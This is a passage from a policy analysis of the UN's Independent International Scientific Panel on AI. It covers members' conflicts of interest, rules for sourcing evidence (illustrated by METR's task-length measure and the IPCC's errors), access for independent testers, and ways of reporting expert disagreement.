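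Panel members can also feel pressure from how their employer is likely to react. Oweke notes that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. A member from such a company might hesitate over a paragraph that criticises it, even if nobody at work had ever mentioned the Panel.

The UN relies on two safeguards here. The first is the members' status as "experts on mission", a category for people who work for the UN without being its officials. This status binds members to UN rules on conduct and to the promise not to take instructions, but they keep their salaries and shares.

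The second safeguard is disclosure. The June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but governments made disclosure compulsory in the final resolution. In its public description of the rule, however, the UN does not say who reads the declarations or what happens when one reveals a problem.

### What happens after disclosure

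A declaration is useful only if someone reads it, decides whether the interest is a conflict, and acts. Other bodies have gone further than the UN Panel, in different ways. The first three rows of this table follow a comparison by Tucker and colleagues.

| Body | How it handles declarations | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Puts each member's form in a searchable public database | Each member's declared ties |
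| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports | Ties that bear on the work in hand |
| IPCC | Has a standing committee review confidential forms | The rules, but not the ties |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Publishes declarations and bars certain ties to AI providers | Declared ties, and whether they break the rule |
| UN Panel | Requires disclosure but publishes biographies only | Employers and main posts |

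A public database lets journalists and rival scientists look for ties that a member failed to declare. Disclosure before a meeting lets the group ask someone to step aside before they take part. Under the IPCC's confidential system, people may be more willing to mention a spouse's investments or a job offer, but outsiders have to trust the committee. That is a lot to ask of the public when a body is new, which may be why Tucker and colleagues prefer published, itemised declarations for the UN Panel.

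Publishing experts' interests doesn't remove their conflicts. In March 2024 the company D&A Pharma won a court case against the European Commission and the EU's medicines agency. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), by the human rights organisation Irish Council for Civil Liberties, cites the case as a successful challenge to experts' impartiality. The EU's food safety authority (EFSA) combines disclosure with screening, according to its *Trusted science*. EFSA staff check every declaration for conflicts, and people who work for the food industry face restrictions regardless of the details of their case.

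#### The EU's scientific panel

The closest comparison is the scientific panel that advises the European Commission's AI Office on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), experts on the panel may not work for a provider of AI systems during their two-year terms, as employees or contractors, if the work could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant facts about close family, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations, and the AI Office may dismiss an expert who breaks the rules.

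An earlier draft was stricter and said that experts should have no "financial or other interests" in an AI provider, as ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) records. The final ban covers only employment and contracts. An expert with shares in an AI company must declare them but is not automatically disqualified.

Yoshua Bengio sits on both panels. The European Commission publishes all its experts' declarations of interests, including his, while the UN's page on its co-chair has only a three-line biography.

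The EU panel is much less independent of its host. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure, and the Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. This is reasonable for a body whose job is to help the Commission enforce a law. If the UN copied the whole design, officials would gain the influence that member states tried to deny them, but the UN could easily adopt the rules on members' interests.

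### Should company scientists be members?

The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, supports admitting experts who appear to have conflicts of interest. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* notes that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that those positions can bring a panel knowledge it needs. The Partnership therefore judges each case separately instead of applying fixed rules, and relies heavily on the academy that nominates the candidate. That academy knows the candidate best, but it also wants its candidate to succeed.

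The argument is strong for AI because a few companies hold much of the practical knowledge about training and running the largest models, and people who have done this work may notice mistakes that outsiders miss. The ozone assessments have also used industry experts.

ICCL takes the opposite view and quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." It adds that AI companies have spent years funding academics to influence regulators indirectly. This complicates the case for exclusion too, because if university researchers also depend on company money, banning company employees removes only the most visible interests. ICCL proposes selecting academics more carefully and expects Europe to have enough good ones with public funding.

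The EU's experience partly supports that view. The Commission filled all 60 seats under its rules, and the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes a group with industry experience. People who have left a company can serve because the ban applies only during an expert's term. Companies can contribute through a separate Advisory Forum, whose 174 members include industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The Commission announced both bodies only in June 2026, so it is too early to know whether the scientific panel's advice suffers without current company staff.

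A company employee on the EU panel could end up helping to police her own employer, while the UN Panel reviews research and has no power over any company, so the case for a complete ban is weaker at the UN. A ban could also deprive the UN Panel of some of the regional knowledge that governments wanted it to have. Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, and in countries with few well-funded laboratories, a foreign company may be one of the better places for a researcher to work.

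The UN had far more candidates than seats. The Panel may also consult outside experts informally, so it could draw on company knowledge without having company employees help write the findings. For the 2029 appointments, a ban on current employees of major AI developers seems the better default, with published reasons for any exception.

For the present members, who have more than two years left to serve, Tucker and colleagues recommend published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts and rules on when a member must step aside. Such rules should at least keep members from drafting passages about their employers' products. They leave these reforms to member states and the UN Secretariat. That could take a while, but the 40 experts could publish their own declarations now.

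## Selecting evidence, including evidence from AI companies

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may only synthesise existing research, so its reports could depend on evidence from AI companies even if none of its 40 experts has a conflict of interest. In its July report, the Panel said that the private sector produced 91% of notable new models in 2025. It also said that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems and choose which results to share with governments. If a company runs ten tests and publishes seven, an assessor can weigh those seven fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

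Rules on members' interests can't fix this, so an assessment also needs rules about which sources its authors may use and how to show readers where a finding came from.

### Which sources to admit

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the Safety Report's rules on evidence before the first edition. Under these rules, authors should consider scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence, cite only high-quality sources and acknowledge their limits, and be open about their sources and contributors' interests. The rules allow some sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly. They don't define "high-quality", so in practice the chair, who has the final say on content, decides what qualifies. The rules were written for the first edition and were meant to be reviewed before any later one, but in July 2025 the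 UK government still presented them as in force.

The UN Panel has no published equivalent. Its July report has 386 references in a single numbered list that combines journal articles, preprints (papers posted before peer review), company blog posts and news stories.

Excluding preprints would make the evidence more reliable but also older. In March 2025, the research organisation METR posted its main paper on how long a task AI systems can complete. The UN Panel cites the peer-reviewed version, dated 2026. An assessment limited to peer-reviewed papers could not have used the finding for most of a year, during which several generations of models came out. A better rule is to admit preprints, label them, and prefer those whose data and code other researchers can check.

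Company reports are harder to judge because their value depends on the claim. A company knows better than anyone what its staff did when a model misbehaved, but it has an interest in making its product appear to work well. Admissions that hurt the company's interests deserve more trust. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second edition of the Safety Report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Even this admission partly serves the developers' interests, because describing a model as dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

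Some authors will know of confidential results through their jobs or contacts. Outsiders can't check a finding that relies on these results, but authors who ignore them may endorse a statement they know is out of date. The Safety Report's principles make an exception to openness for government secrets but have no rule on trade secrets. A sensible compromise would let authors treat confidential information as a reason to search for public evidence or soften a claim, but never as the only support for a finding.

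Companies can also help by reviewing drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft of the 2026 Safety Report, and the writing team decided which comments to accept. Company reviewers can catch technical mistakes this way without controlling the text, but readers could better judge their influence if the comments were public.

### The false glacier date

The IPCC learned from a single paragraph that weak sourcing can be damaging. Its 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, perhaps sooner, if warming continued at the current rate. No glaciologist had published research to support that date.

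The IPCC authors cited a 2005 report by the conservation organisation WWF, which had taken the 2035 date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article reporting the view of an Indian glaciologist. They also wrote that the Himalayan glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although the Himalaya has far less ice than that. A 1996 UNESCO study gave the same two areas, but for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and for the year 2350, so somebody had probably transposed the digits.

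The date went uncorrected for almost three years. In January 2010 the IPCC's leaders acknowledged that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The claim was not in the summary for policymakers, but it damaged the reputation of the whole assessment.

Two months later, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The Council's report, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), found that the IPCC already had rules for unreviewed sources but that authors did not always follow them. Reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly.

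The Council asked for clearer guidance, a list of unacceptable sources, and labels on unreviewed material. It did not recommend a ban on unreviewed sources, which would have removed much of the evidence from parts of the assessment. In the IPCC's third assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science but only 36% of those on ways to limit climate change, where authors rely on government and industry data.

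The IPCC revised its procedures in 2010 and 2011. The main rules on sources are now these:

- Author teams must check the quality and validity of every source before they use it.
- Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications are unacceptable.
- Authors who want to use a source that the public cannot obtain must send a copy to the IPCC's support staff, so that reviewers can ask to see it.
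- A separate procedure covers possible errors that come to light after publication.

The IPCC did not take up the idea of labels, and its reports still list reviewed and unreviewed sources together.

Banning magazines as sources would not by itself have prevented the glacier error, because the authors cited WWF, not *New Scientist*. They would have caught it by following the reference back to look for the original glacier measurements. AI assessment authors need to trace claims back to the original evidence in the same way.

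### Tracing one claim about AI

In the summary of its July 2026 report, the UN Panel writes that "one study" found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The sentence does not name the study or give a reference. A chart later in the report shows doubling times of 6.6 and 4.6 months and credits Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that Epoch calculated these doubling times from measurements taken directly from METR, so the chart can't count as an independent second source.

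METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. It works in four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. It has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, currently six times each, and checks for runs in which the agent cheated.
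3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. If a task takes a human time *t*, the chance is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the model's "time horizon".
4. It plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates to find how quickly *h* doubles.

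The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and possibly a faster pace since 2024.

The UN Panel's sentence leaves out much of this. The chart's two doubling times describe different periods, one before October 2024 and one after, but "four to seven months" makes them look like a margin of error. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time means an 11-fold increase, and a four-month doubling time means a 64-fold one. The experts also did not mention that "can accomplish" means success about half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours.

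The experts then wrote that, at this rate, AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. METR's tests are a weak basis for that projection because only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set take eight hours or longer (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. METR added the warning to its website on 8 May 2026, the same date the UN Panel's reference list gives for the page, so the experts appear to have cited the version with the warning and left the warning out.

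METR has published other limits. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for uncertain human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60%. METR expects the error to be greatest for the most capable models, which could make recent progress look faster than it was. If the error were the same percentage for every model, the doubling time would not change. The horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by sight.

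#### Who pays for the measurements

METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, which also helps run the Safety Report's secretariat. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones.

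METR does depend on AI companies for access to models and for free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided these, and a company unhappy with METR's findings could stop. The 2025 paper lists one author's affiliation as Anthropic, though that author did the work while at METR. None of this makes the measurements wrong, and METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, which is more than most companies do.

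### What a provenance note would look like

A provenance note tells readers who produced a finding, how, and with whose help. For the claim about task length, it could read:

METR, a nonprofit, measured the length of tasks AI agents can complete by comparing them with human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if the model succeeds about half the time. Epoch AI calculated from METR's data, without making separate measurements, that this length doubled about every seven months before October 2024 and every four to five months afterwards. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the trend does not show that AI can do week-long tasks. The original study is peer-reviewed, but later results come from METR's website. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free access to their models.

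Readers would not want a paragraph like this after every sentence, so the UN Panel could put the notes in an annex, one for each factual claim in the summary. The text itself would then carry only a short label, such as "company figure" or "outside test with company access".

Several other claims in the July report need such a label:

| Claim in the July report | What lies behind it | What a note would add |
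|---|---|---|
| AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code | A blog post by Google's chief executive | One company's figure about itself, not an industry average |
| An AI health assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a foreign rival | A trade-magazine article about an assistant built on GigaChat | The model comes from Sberbank, which employs a Panel member |
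| More than a billion people use conversational AI every week | Companies' own user counts, according to a footnote in a later chapter | No provider publishes a comparable total across companies |

The claim about the health assistant probably would not have met the IPCC's rule on magazines. The experts did not name the product or its maker, so a health minister reading the report has no reason to think the comparison might be promotional.

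### Does the Panel rely on the evidence it criticises?

A week after the report came out, Tucker and colleagues accused the UN Panel of inconsistency. The Panel had warned that developers assess their own systems, yet it based its claims about AI's capabilities largely on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Tucker and colleagues cited benchmark scores and the doubling time of the length of tasks AI can complete as examples.

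Google's figure for AI-written code is a better example for their criticism than the doubling time, which comes from METR, a group that is neither an AI developer nor paid by one. The report's box on cyberattacks is also a better example, because it relies heavily on Anthropic's account of its own model, Mythos.

The argument for using evidence from AI companies is that little would remain without it. When the experts were writing, only Anthropic and its chosen partners could test Mythos, because the company had restricted access. Without Anthropic's account, the experts could have said almost nothing about a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, and governments would have learned about it from the press or from the company.

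Tucker and colleagues asked the UN Panel to state how it corrects for the source of its evidence, and the July report contains no such method. The preceding argument is a good one against exclusion, but they did not ask for exclusion.

The box on cyberattacks also contains an example of what a correction could involve. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began using advanced models including Mythos and reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla was not wholly independent, because it worked with Anthropic's model, but its engineers had to confirm and repair real flaws in their own product. The experts could have separated claims that an outsider had confirmed in this way from those that rested on Anthropic's word alone.

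### What independent testing could add

Independent testers could compare models from different companies by the same method and publish results that a developer would rather leave out. They could also test what developers neglect, such as safety in languages with little training data. The UN Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in these languages than in English, which matters to many of the governments the Panel serves.

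Testers can do this only with adequate access, and Kalkar and colleagues describe how companies control it. Developers largely decide what outsiders assess and what becomes public, and some have limited information about their models or allowed very little time. For an assessment to rely on the results, testers would need at least the following:

- **The right version.** A finding about one version of a model, in one setting, may not apply to the next version or to a different use.
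- **Enough time and computing.** METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks. It lacks the staff to cover every release, and its list of recent models without a time horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.
- **A view inside the model.** Some methods for detecting deception examine a model's internal activity, which an outsider cannot see by typing questions.
- **Freedom to publish.** A test that stays confidential does nothing for the UN Panel.

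In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun. The promises are also voluntary, and new American laws only partly make up for this. California will certify independent testers but will not require developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits for catastrophic risks, starting in 2028.

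For each report, the UN Panel could publish a list of the findings that are supported only by a developer's own claims, and the access an outside tester would need to check them. Governments that license testers or negotiate with companies could then request that specific access.

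## Reporting scientific disagreement

Experts can read the same studies and disagree about what they show. When they write a report together, they can state the disagreement or look for wording that covers all their views. The second approach often produces harmonised findings, where authors merge different conclusions into one wording for reasons other than new evidence. Governments sometimes demand this, but authors also do it unprompted.

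### Why authors harmonise on their own

The most common reason for vague wording is that a group needs a text everyone can sign. Suppose half of a drafting team expects AI to help amateurs make biological weapons within five years, and the other half expects a lack of laboratory skill to stop them. Both can accept "AI may increase the risk of biological misuse". The sentence is true on either view, so a health minister learns almost nothing from it about how much to spend on defences.

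Authors may also fear being attacked for raising a false alarm. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened to NASA scientists who found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic in January 1992, a sign that severe ozone loss could follow in spring. They warned the public in February. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected, the cloud particles on which the reactions take place did not form, and no ozone hole appeared. An editorial in the *Washington Times* accused NASA of ideological environmentalism. A NASA spokesman then said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011 an ozone hole did form over the Arctic, comparable to some over Antarctica.

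Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that for many climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses had been of worse outcomes than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of the reports, recalled that industry had vilified Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity. Harris thought this had made later authors more cautious.

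Scientists can also reward each other for caution. Hansen (2007), a climate modeller, wrote about John Mercer, who warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could lead to the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen had the impression, which he did not measure, that colleagues who called Mercer's paper alarmist came across as more authoritative, and that cautious scientists were more successful at winning research money.

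Finally, authors can leave out what they cannot agree on. According to IEEE Spectrum, IPCC authors sometimes omit hotly debated items to get their main points across. Readers are less likely to notice an omission than a vague sentence.

### Convergence or agreed wording?

Agreement between experts is often real, since they may start far apart and change their minds after looking at the evidence. But they may also agree only on wording. To tell which has happened, an assessment's organisers could ask each author privately for an estimate before drafting starts and again at the end. The authors have converged if their estimates have moved closer together and they can name the study or argument that moved them. Unchanged estimates mean they have agreed only on wording.

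A second group of experts can provide another check. In 2007 the IPCC judged it likely that intense tropical storms would keep increasing. Three years later, ten specialists with widely differing opinions judged it "more likely than not" that the most intense storms would become substantially more frequent. The IPCC's claim was somewhat stronger, but Brysse and colleagues take the two results as a sign that the range of plausible expert opinion was fairly narrow. This is decent evidence of convergence, though both groups drew on much the same research.

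### The missing ice in the sea-level forecast

The best-known case of harmonising by omission is the IPCC's 2007 forecast that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) criticised the forecast in *Science* within months. Michael Oppenheimer was a lead author of several IPCC reports. The article argues from examples and contains no statistical test.

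The forecast covered the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the slow response of ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster. Satellites had already observed ice movements that the models could not reproduce. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres.

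The IPCC authors had at least four options, which Brysse and colleagues reconstructed partly from interviews:

1. Use the existing ice-sheet models and warn readers about their faults.
2. Use several simpler methods, print all the results and discuss how far to trust each one.
3. Publish the range as a probable minimum.
4. Calculate the parts they understood and assume that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate.

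They chose the fourth. Three of them later said it was the best judgement they could make with the information they had. Studies using the simpler methods were only just appearing and had not yet passed peer review.

Oppenheimer and colleagues objected mainly that the new range could mislead policymakers. Its top was lower than in the previous IPCC report, which could suggest that scientists had become more certain and less worried, just when the behavior of the ice was giving them reasons for doubt. The new report's summary included a caveat that the ice sheets might contribute more, but people tend to remember a number and forget the caveat beside it, an effect known as anchoring.

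*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a 2008 letter in *Science*, called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The critics could not observe the drafting discussions, and a lack of good models, rather than pressure to agree, could explain the omission. The IPCC's next report gave estimates about 60% higher, according to Skeptical Science's *Vision Prize*. The increase is consistent with the criticism but does not show what caused the omission.

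Whatever the cause, the third option would have taken a few words, such as "at least 18 to 59 centimetres, because we cannot yet estimate faster ice loss". An engineer designing a sea wall would then have known that 59 centimetres was not an upper limit.

### Do assessments usually err on the side of caution?

Brysse and colleagues think that scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a less dramatic one, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". To test this, they gathered earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with outcomes and interviewed ozone scientists and specialists on West Antarctica between 2008 and 2011.

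Sea level provides the clearest evidence for the idea that the IPCC underestimates climate change. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had projected. Temperature fits the idea less well, because the warming of 0.33°C over the 16 years after 1990 was within the upper part of the IPCC's range.

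Other results go against the idea that scientific assessments tend to understate climate change. Brysse and colleagues themselves cite a 2008 study by Roger Pielke, who compared successive IPCC reports with later observations. The IPCC's first report projected more warming than occurred, and sea level rose less than its median projection. The temperature projections in the next three reports were in line with observations. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for actual emissions and other influences on the climate. These projections are weak evidence about committees, because they came from models and nobody had to negotiate them. But an IPCC team did produce the false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan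 glaciers, which was far too early.

There is good evidence that projections of sea level rise have been cautious, but little evidence that this is a general rule. The comparisons that Brysse and colleagues gathered cover few quantities, and their data partly overlap. Brysse and colleagues also count the omission of greenhouse gases from melting permafrost as a sign of caution, although there was no forecast to check against an outcome.

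AI assessments may not lean the same way as climate assessments. Critics mostly accused climate scientists of exaggerating, but they accuse AI experts of both exaggerating and understating the risks. Some of the most prominent AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio, have warned publicly about catastrophe for years. A group could understate a danger because its members want to seem sober, or overstate it because of views its members already held. Without a record of what each member thought, outsiders can't tell which happened.

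### Forty experts and one number

Suppose a panel of 40 has to estimate the chance that a certain kind of AI accident will happen by 2030. Twenty-eight members say 5% and 12 say 60%. The mean is (28 × 5 + 12 × 60) / 40, or 21.5%, an estimate that no member gave. The median is 5%, because more than half the members said 5%, and would still be 5% if the other 12 had said 99%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 13%. All three calculations are correct, so whoever picks the formula has considerable influence over the finding.

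The disagreement matters because the two groups' figures would lead to different decisions. Suppose protection costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is 60%, since the expected loss is $60 million, but not if the probability is 5%, since the expected loss is then only $5 million.

A minister who trusts all 40 members equally should use the mean, 21.5%, as the chance and buy the protection. But she could not tell from a report that printed only the mean how much it would be worth to find out who is right. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the majority is right and a 30% chance that the minority is, in proportion to their numbers. If a study could settle the question before she had to decide, she would accept the $5 million expected loss if the majority were right and spend $10 million on protection if the minority were,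 for an average of $6.5 million. Without the study she would spend $10 million, so it would be worth paying up to $3.5 million for it.

Left to negotiate a sentence, the panel would probably write that the risk is "low but cannot be ruled out". It should print something like this instead:

Twenty-eight of the 40 members put the probability of such an accident by 2030 at about 5%, and 12 put it at about 60%. The majority rely on records of past incidents, which contain few serious cases. The minority consider those records out of date because they cover systems that could not act without supervision. Both groups expect trials due next year to bring their estimates closer together. Members gave their estimates privately before drafting, and nobody changed sides afterwards.

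The numbers describe the panel, not scientists as a whole. If the 12 were the only members who had studied this kind of accident, readers would also need to know that.

### Calibrated language

Calibrated language means fixed words with stated meanings, and the IPCC's version is the usual model. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between its sources as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they judge their confidence in the finding, on five levels from very low to very high. Confidence is highest with robust evidence and high agreement, and lowest with limited evidence and low agreement.

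If authors can put a probability on a result, they use a second scale. The third column of the table shows where the imaginary panel's estimates would fall.

| IPCC term | Probability | Matching estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | None |
| Very likely | 90–100% | None |
| Likely | 66–100% | None |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | The minority's 60% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | The mean of 21.5% |
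| Very unlikely | 0–10% | The majority's 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | None |

The scale keeps authors from relying on vague words like "may" and "could", but it does not determine which of the three figures to use. A panel that reported only "unlikely" would follow the rules but leave out the minority view. The label "low agreement" shows that there is a split, but not what either side thinks.

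Using the scales takes training, and authors can abuse them. The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review found that some IPCC authors had claimed high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to disprove.

Readers also confuse the two scales. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is weak or conflicting, but readers can easily take it to mean that something probably won't happen. In 2007 the IPCC called a human contribution to the rise in intense storms "more likely than not", its term for a probability above 50%. In a later special report it gave such a link "low confidence". Someone comparing the two reports could easily think that the probability had fallen below 50%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found in experiments that people take "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even with the scale in front of them. Printing the percentage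 beside the words in every sentence reduces the problem.

### Structured expert elicitation

An elicitation collects experts' estimates by a fixed procedure, so that the loudest person in the room has less influence:

1. The organisers write a question with a checkable answer, including a date.
2. Each expert answers privately and gives a range as well as a best estimate.
3. The experts see the spread of answers, discuss their reasons and answer again.
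4. The organisers publish the answers or combine them. Some give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

Oppenheimer and colleagues noted that the IPCC could have used expert elicitation to estimate the long-term future of the West Antarctic ice. Elicitation is useful where models are poor and a decision can't wait. It takes weeks of preparation and many hours of experts' time, and the answers depend on who takes part. Readers tend to treat the result as a measurement, even when it combines 40 experts' guesses about something that has never happened.

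Assessments also tend to report only the central estimate. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on a large survey of forecasts by economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters. The panel gave the median estimate of AI's contribution to US productivity growth, about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2% if AI advances rapidly, but not the spread around either figure. In a footnote, it describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, which would include growth unrelated to AI.

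### Minority statements

A signed minority statement lets members who reject a finding explain why in their own words. It should appear next to the finding, and in it the members should give their evidence and say what result would change their minds. Such a statement costs little to print and removes much of the pressure to agree on a single wording.

Members who work for an AI company, or live under a government that dislikes their view, may keep quiet rather than sign a dissenting statement, to avoid repercussions. Allowing anonymous statements would protect them, but readers could no longer judge the dissenters' expertise or interests. Delegates can also exploit dissent by quoting two members out of 40 as proof that scientists are divided. Printing the number of dissenters and the total membership beside the statement makes this harder.

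Members of the UN Panel can refuse only the report as a whole. A member who strongly rejects one paragraph but accepts nearly everything else can still approve the report, because the Panel does not expect members to endorse every point. But readers then never learn of the objection. To record it in the report, the member must refuse the entire report and reject months of shared work, so it is unsurprising that nobody refused in July. Letting members record dissent from individual findings would be a small change to the procedure.

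### Showing rival models separately

When experts disagree because they use different models, a report can show each model's result beside its main assumptions. The UN Panel comes closest to this in its pages on the economy. In the most cautious forecast there, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In others, it adds 5% to 7% to economic output over the same period. In a scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply, and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero.

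Reporting the forecasts separately is much more useful than reporting an average, but the figures are hard to compare. One is for productivity over a decade, another is for output over a decade, and the elicitation's median is a yearly rate. At that median of 1.2% a year, productivity would be almost 13% higher after ten years. Few ministers will notice that this is many times the cautious forecast. Converting the figures to one unit takes time and sometimes requires help from the original researchers.

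Readers may pick the forecast that suits them, assume that the middle one is the most likely, or think that the truth must lie between the extremes. Oppenheimer and colleagues describe the last of these mistakes with the IPCC's emissions scenarios. The scenarios were meant to represent the published research, not to cover everything that could happen, but others used them as the full range of uncertainty.

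### Did the UN Panel smooth over disagreement?

The Panel describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. Tucker and colleagues argue that it did not document the disagreements and instead presented "a smoothed broad consensus". They want the Panel to publish what it counts as consensus, how it treats minority views and how strong the evidence is for each position.

They are right that the Panel's idea of consensus is unclear. A disclaimer in the report says that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous") agreement with the findings, and that no member is expected to endorse every point. But when Maria Ressa presented the report on 1 July, she called it "the minimum we all agree on", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The National understood her to mean that the report included only findings with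 broad scientific consensus.

If all 40 members have to agree, one member can keep a finding out, but if broad agreement is enough, the majority can overrule a few members without recording their disagreement. Readers don't know which rule applied to any sentence.

Ressa also explained how seeking agreement among 40 scientists from different backgrounds affects the report's content. "You build toward the center", she said, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the result as the floor of the Panel's concern, not the ceiling, and offered this candid account of harmonising as a reason to trust the report. Readers who accept it should still want to know what the more worried members think. But negotiation could also have removed reassuring findings, so the situation is not necessarily worse than the report describes.

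The clearest case of missing disagreement concerns the future of AI. At the same briefing, Bengio said the report "really hammers" how uncertain this future is. He said some researchers think progress has reached a plateau, a view he said no evidence supports, while others expect the exponential trend to continue. The report's list of possible trajectories does not include a plateau. It goes from larger models in the short term to self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term, and gives no dates or probabilities. The experts mention shortages of energy and data as obstacles, but do not describe a future in which these stop progress.

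The report also lists seven evidence gaps, where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include jobs, productivity, the environment and the misuse of biology and chemistry. The list is useful to research funders, but a gap is different from a disagreement. On the environment, for example, the Panel cites a lack of standard measurements. It explains why researchers reach different answers only in the entry on productivity, where it says they make different assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI and how many new tasks will appear.

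Bengio told journalists that economists typically disagree because they have different expectations about AI progress. But the Panel had written in a footnote to the elicitation that most of the disagreement remained when the experts considered the same scenario for AI progress, so it was mainly about how labour markets would respond. The difference matters to a finance ministry, which should watch the next models if Bengio is right, but collect better data on employers if the footnote is right.

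In a box on elections, the experts report a dispute. They write that some experts see recent cases as AI-enabled interference, while "others contest that characterization". They don't identify the others or give their reasons, so a delegate learns of the dispute but not how to judge it.

The charge of smoothing over disagreement is therefore fair for the trajectories but too harsh for the economics. Tucker and colleagues weaken the charge slightly by quoting the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than the original. Nobody outside the Panel can show that its members privately disagreed about a plateau. The Panel also had little time, since by Ressa's account the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. But defining words such as "likely" would not have taken long, and the July report contains no scale for them.

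### How the Safety Report marks disagreement

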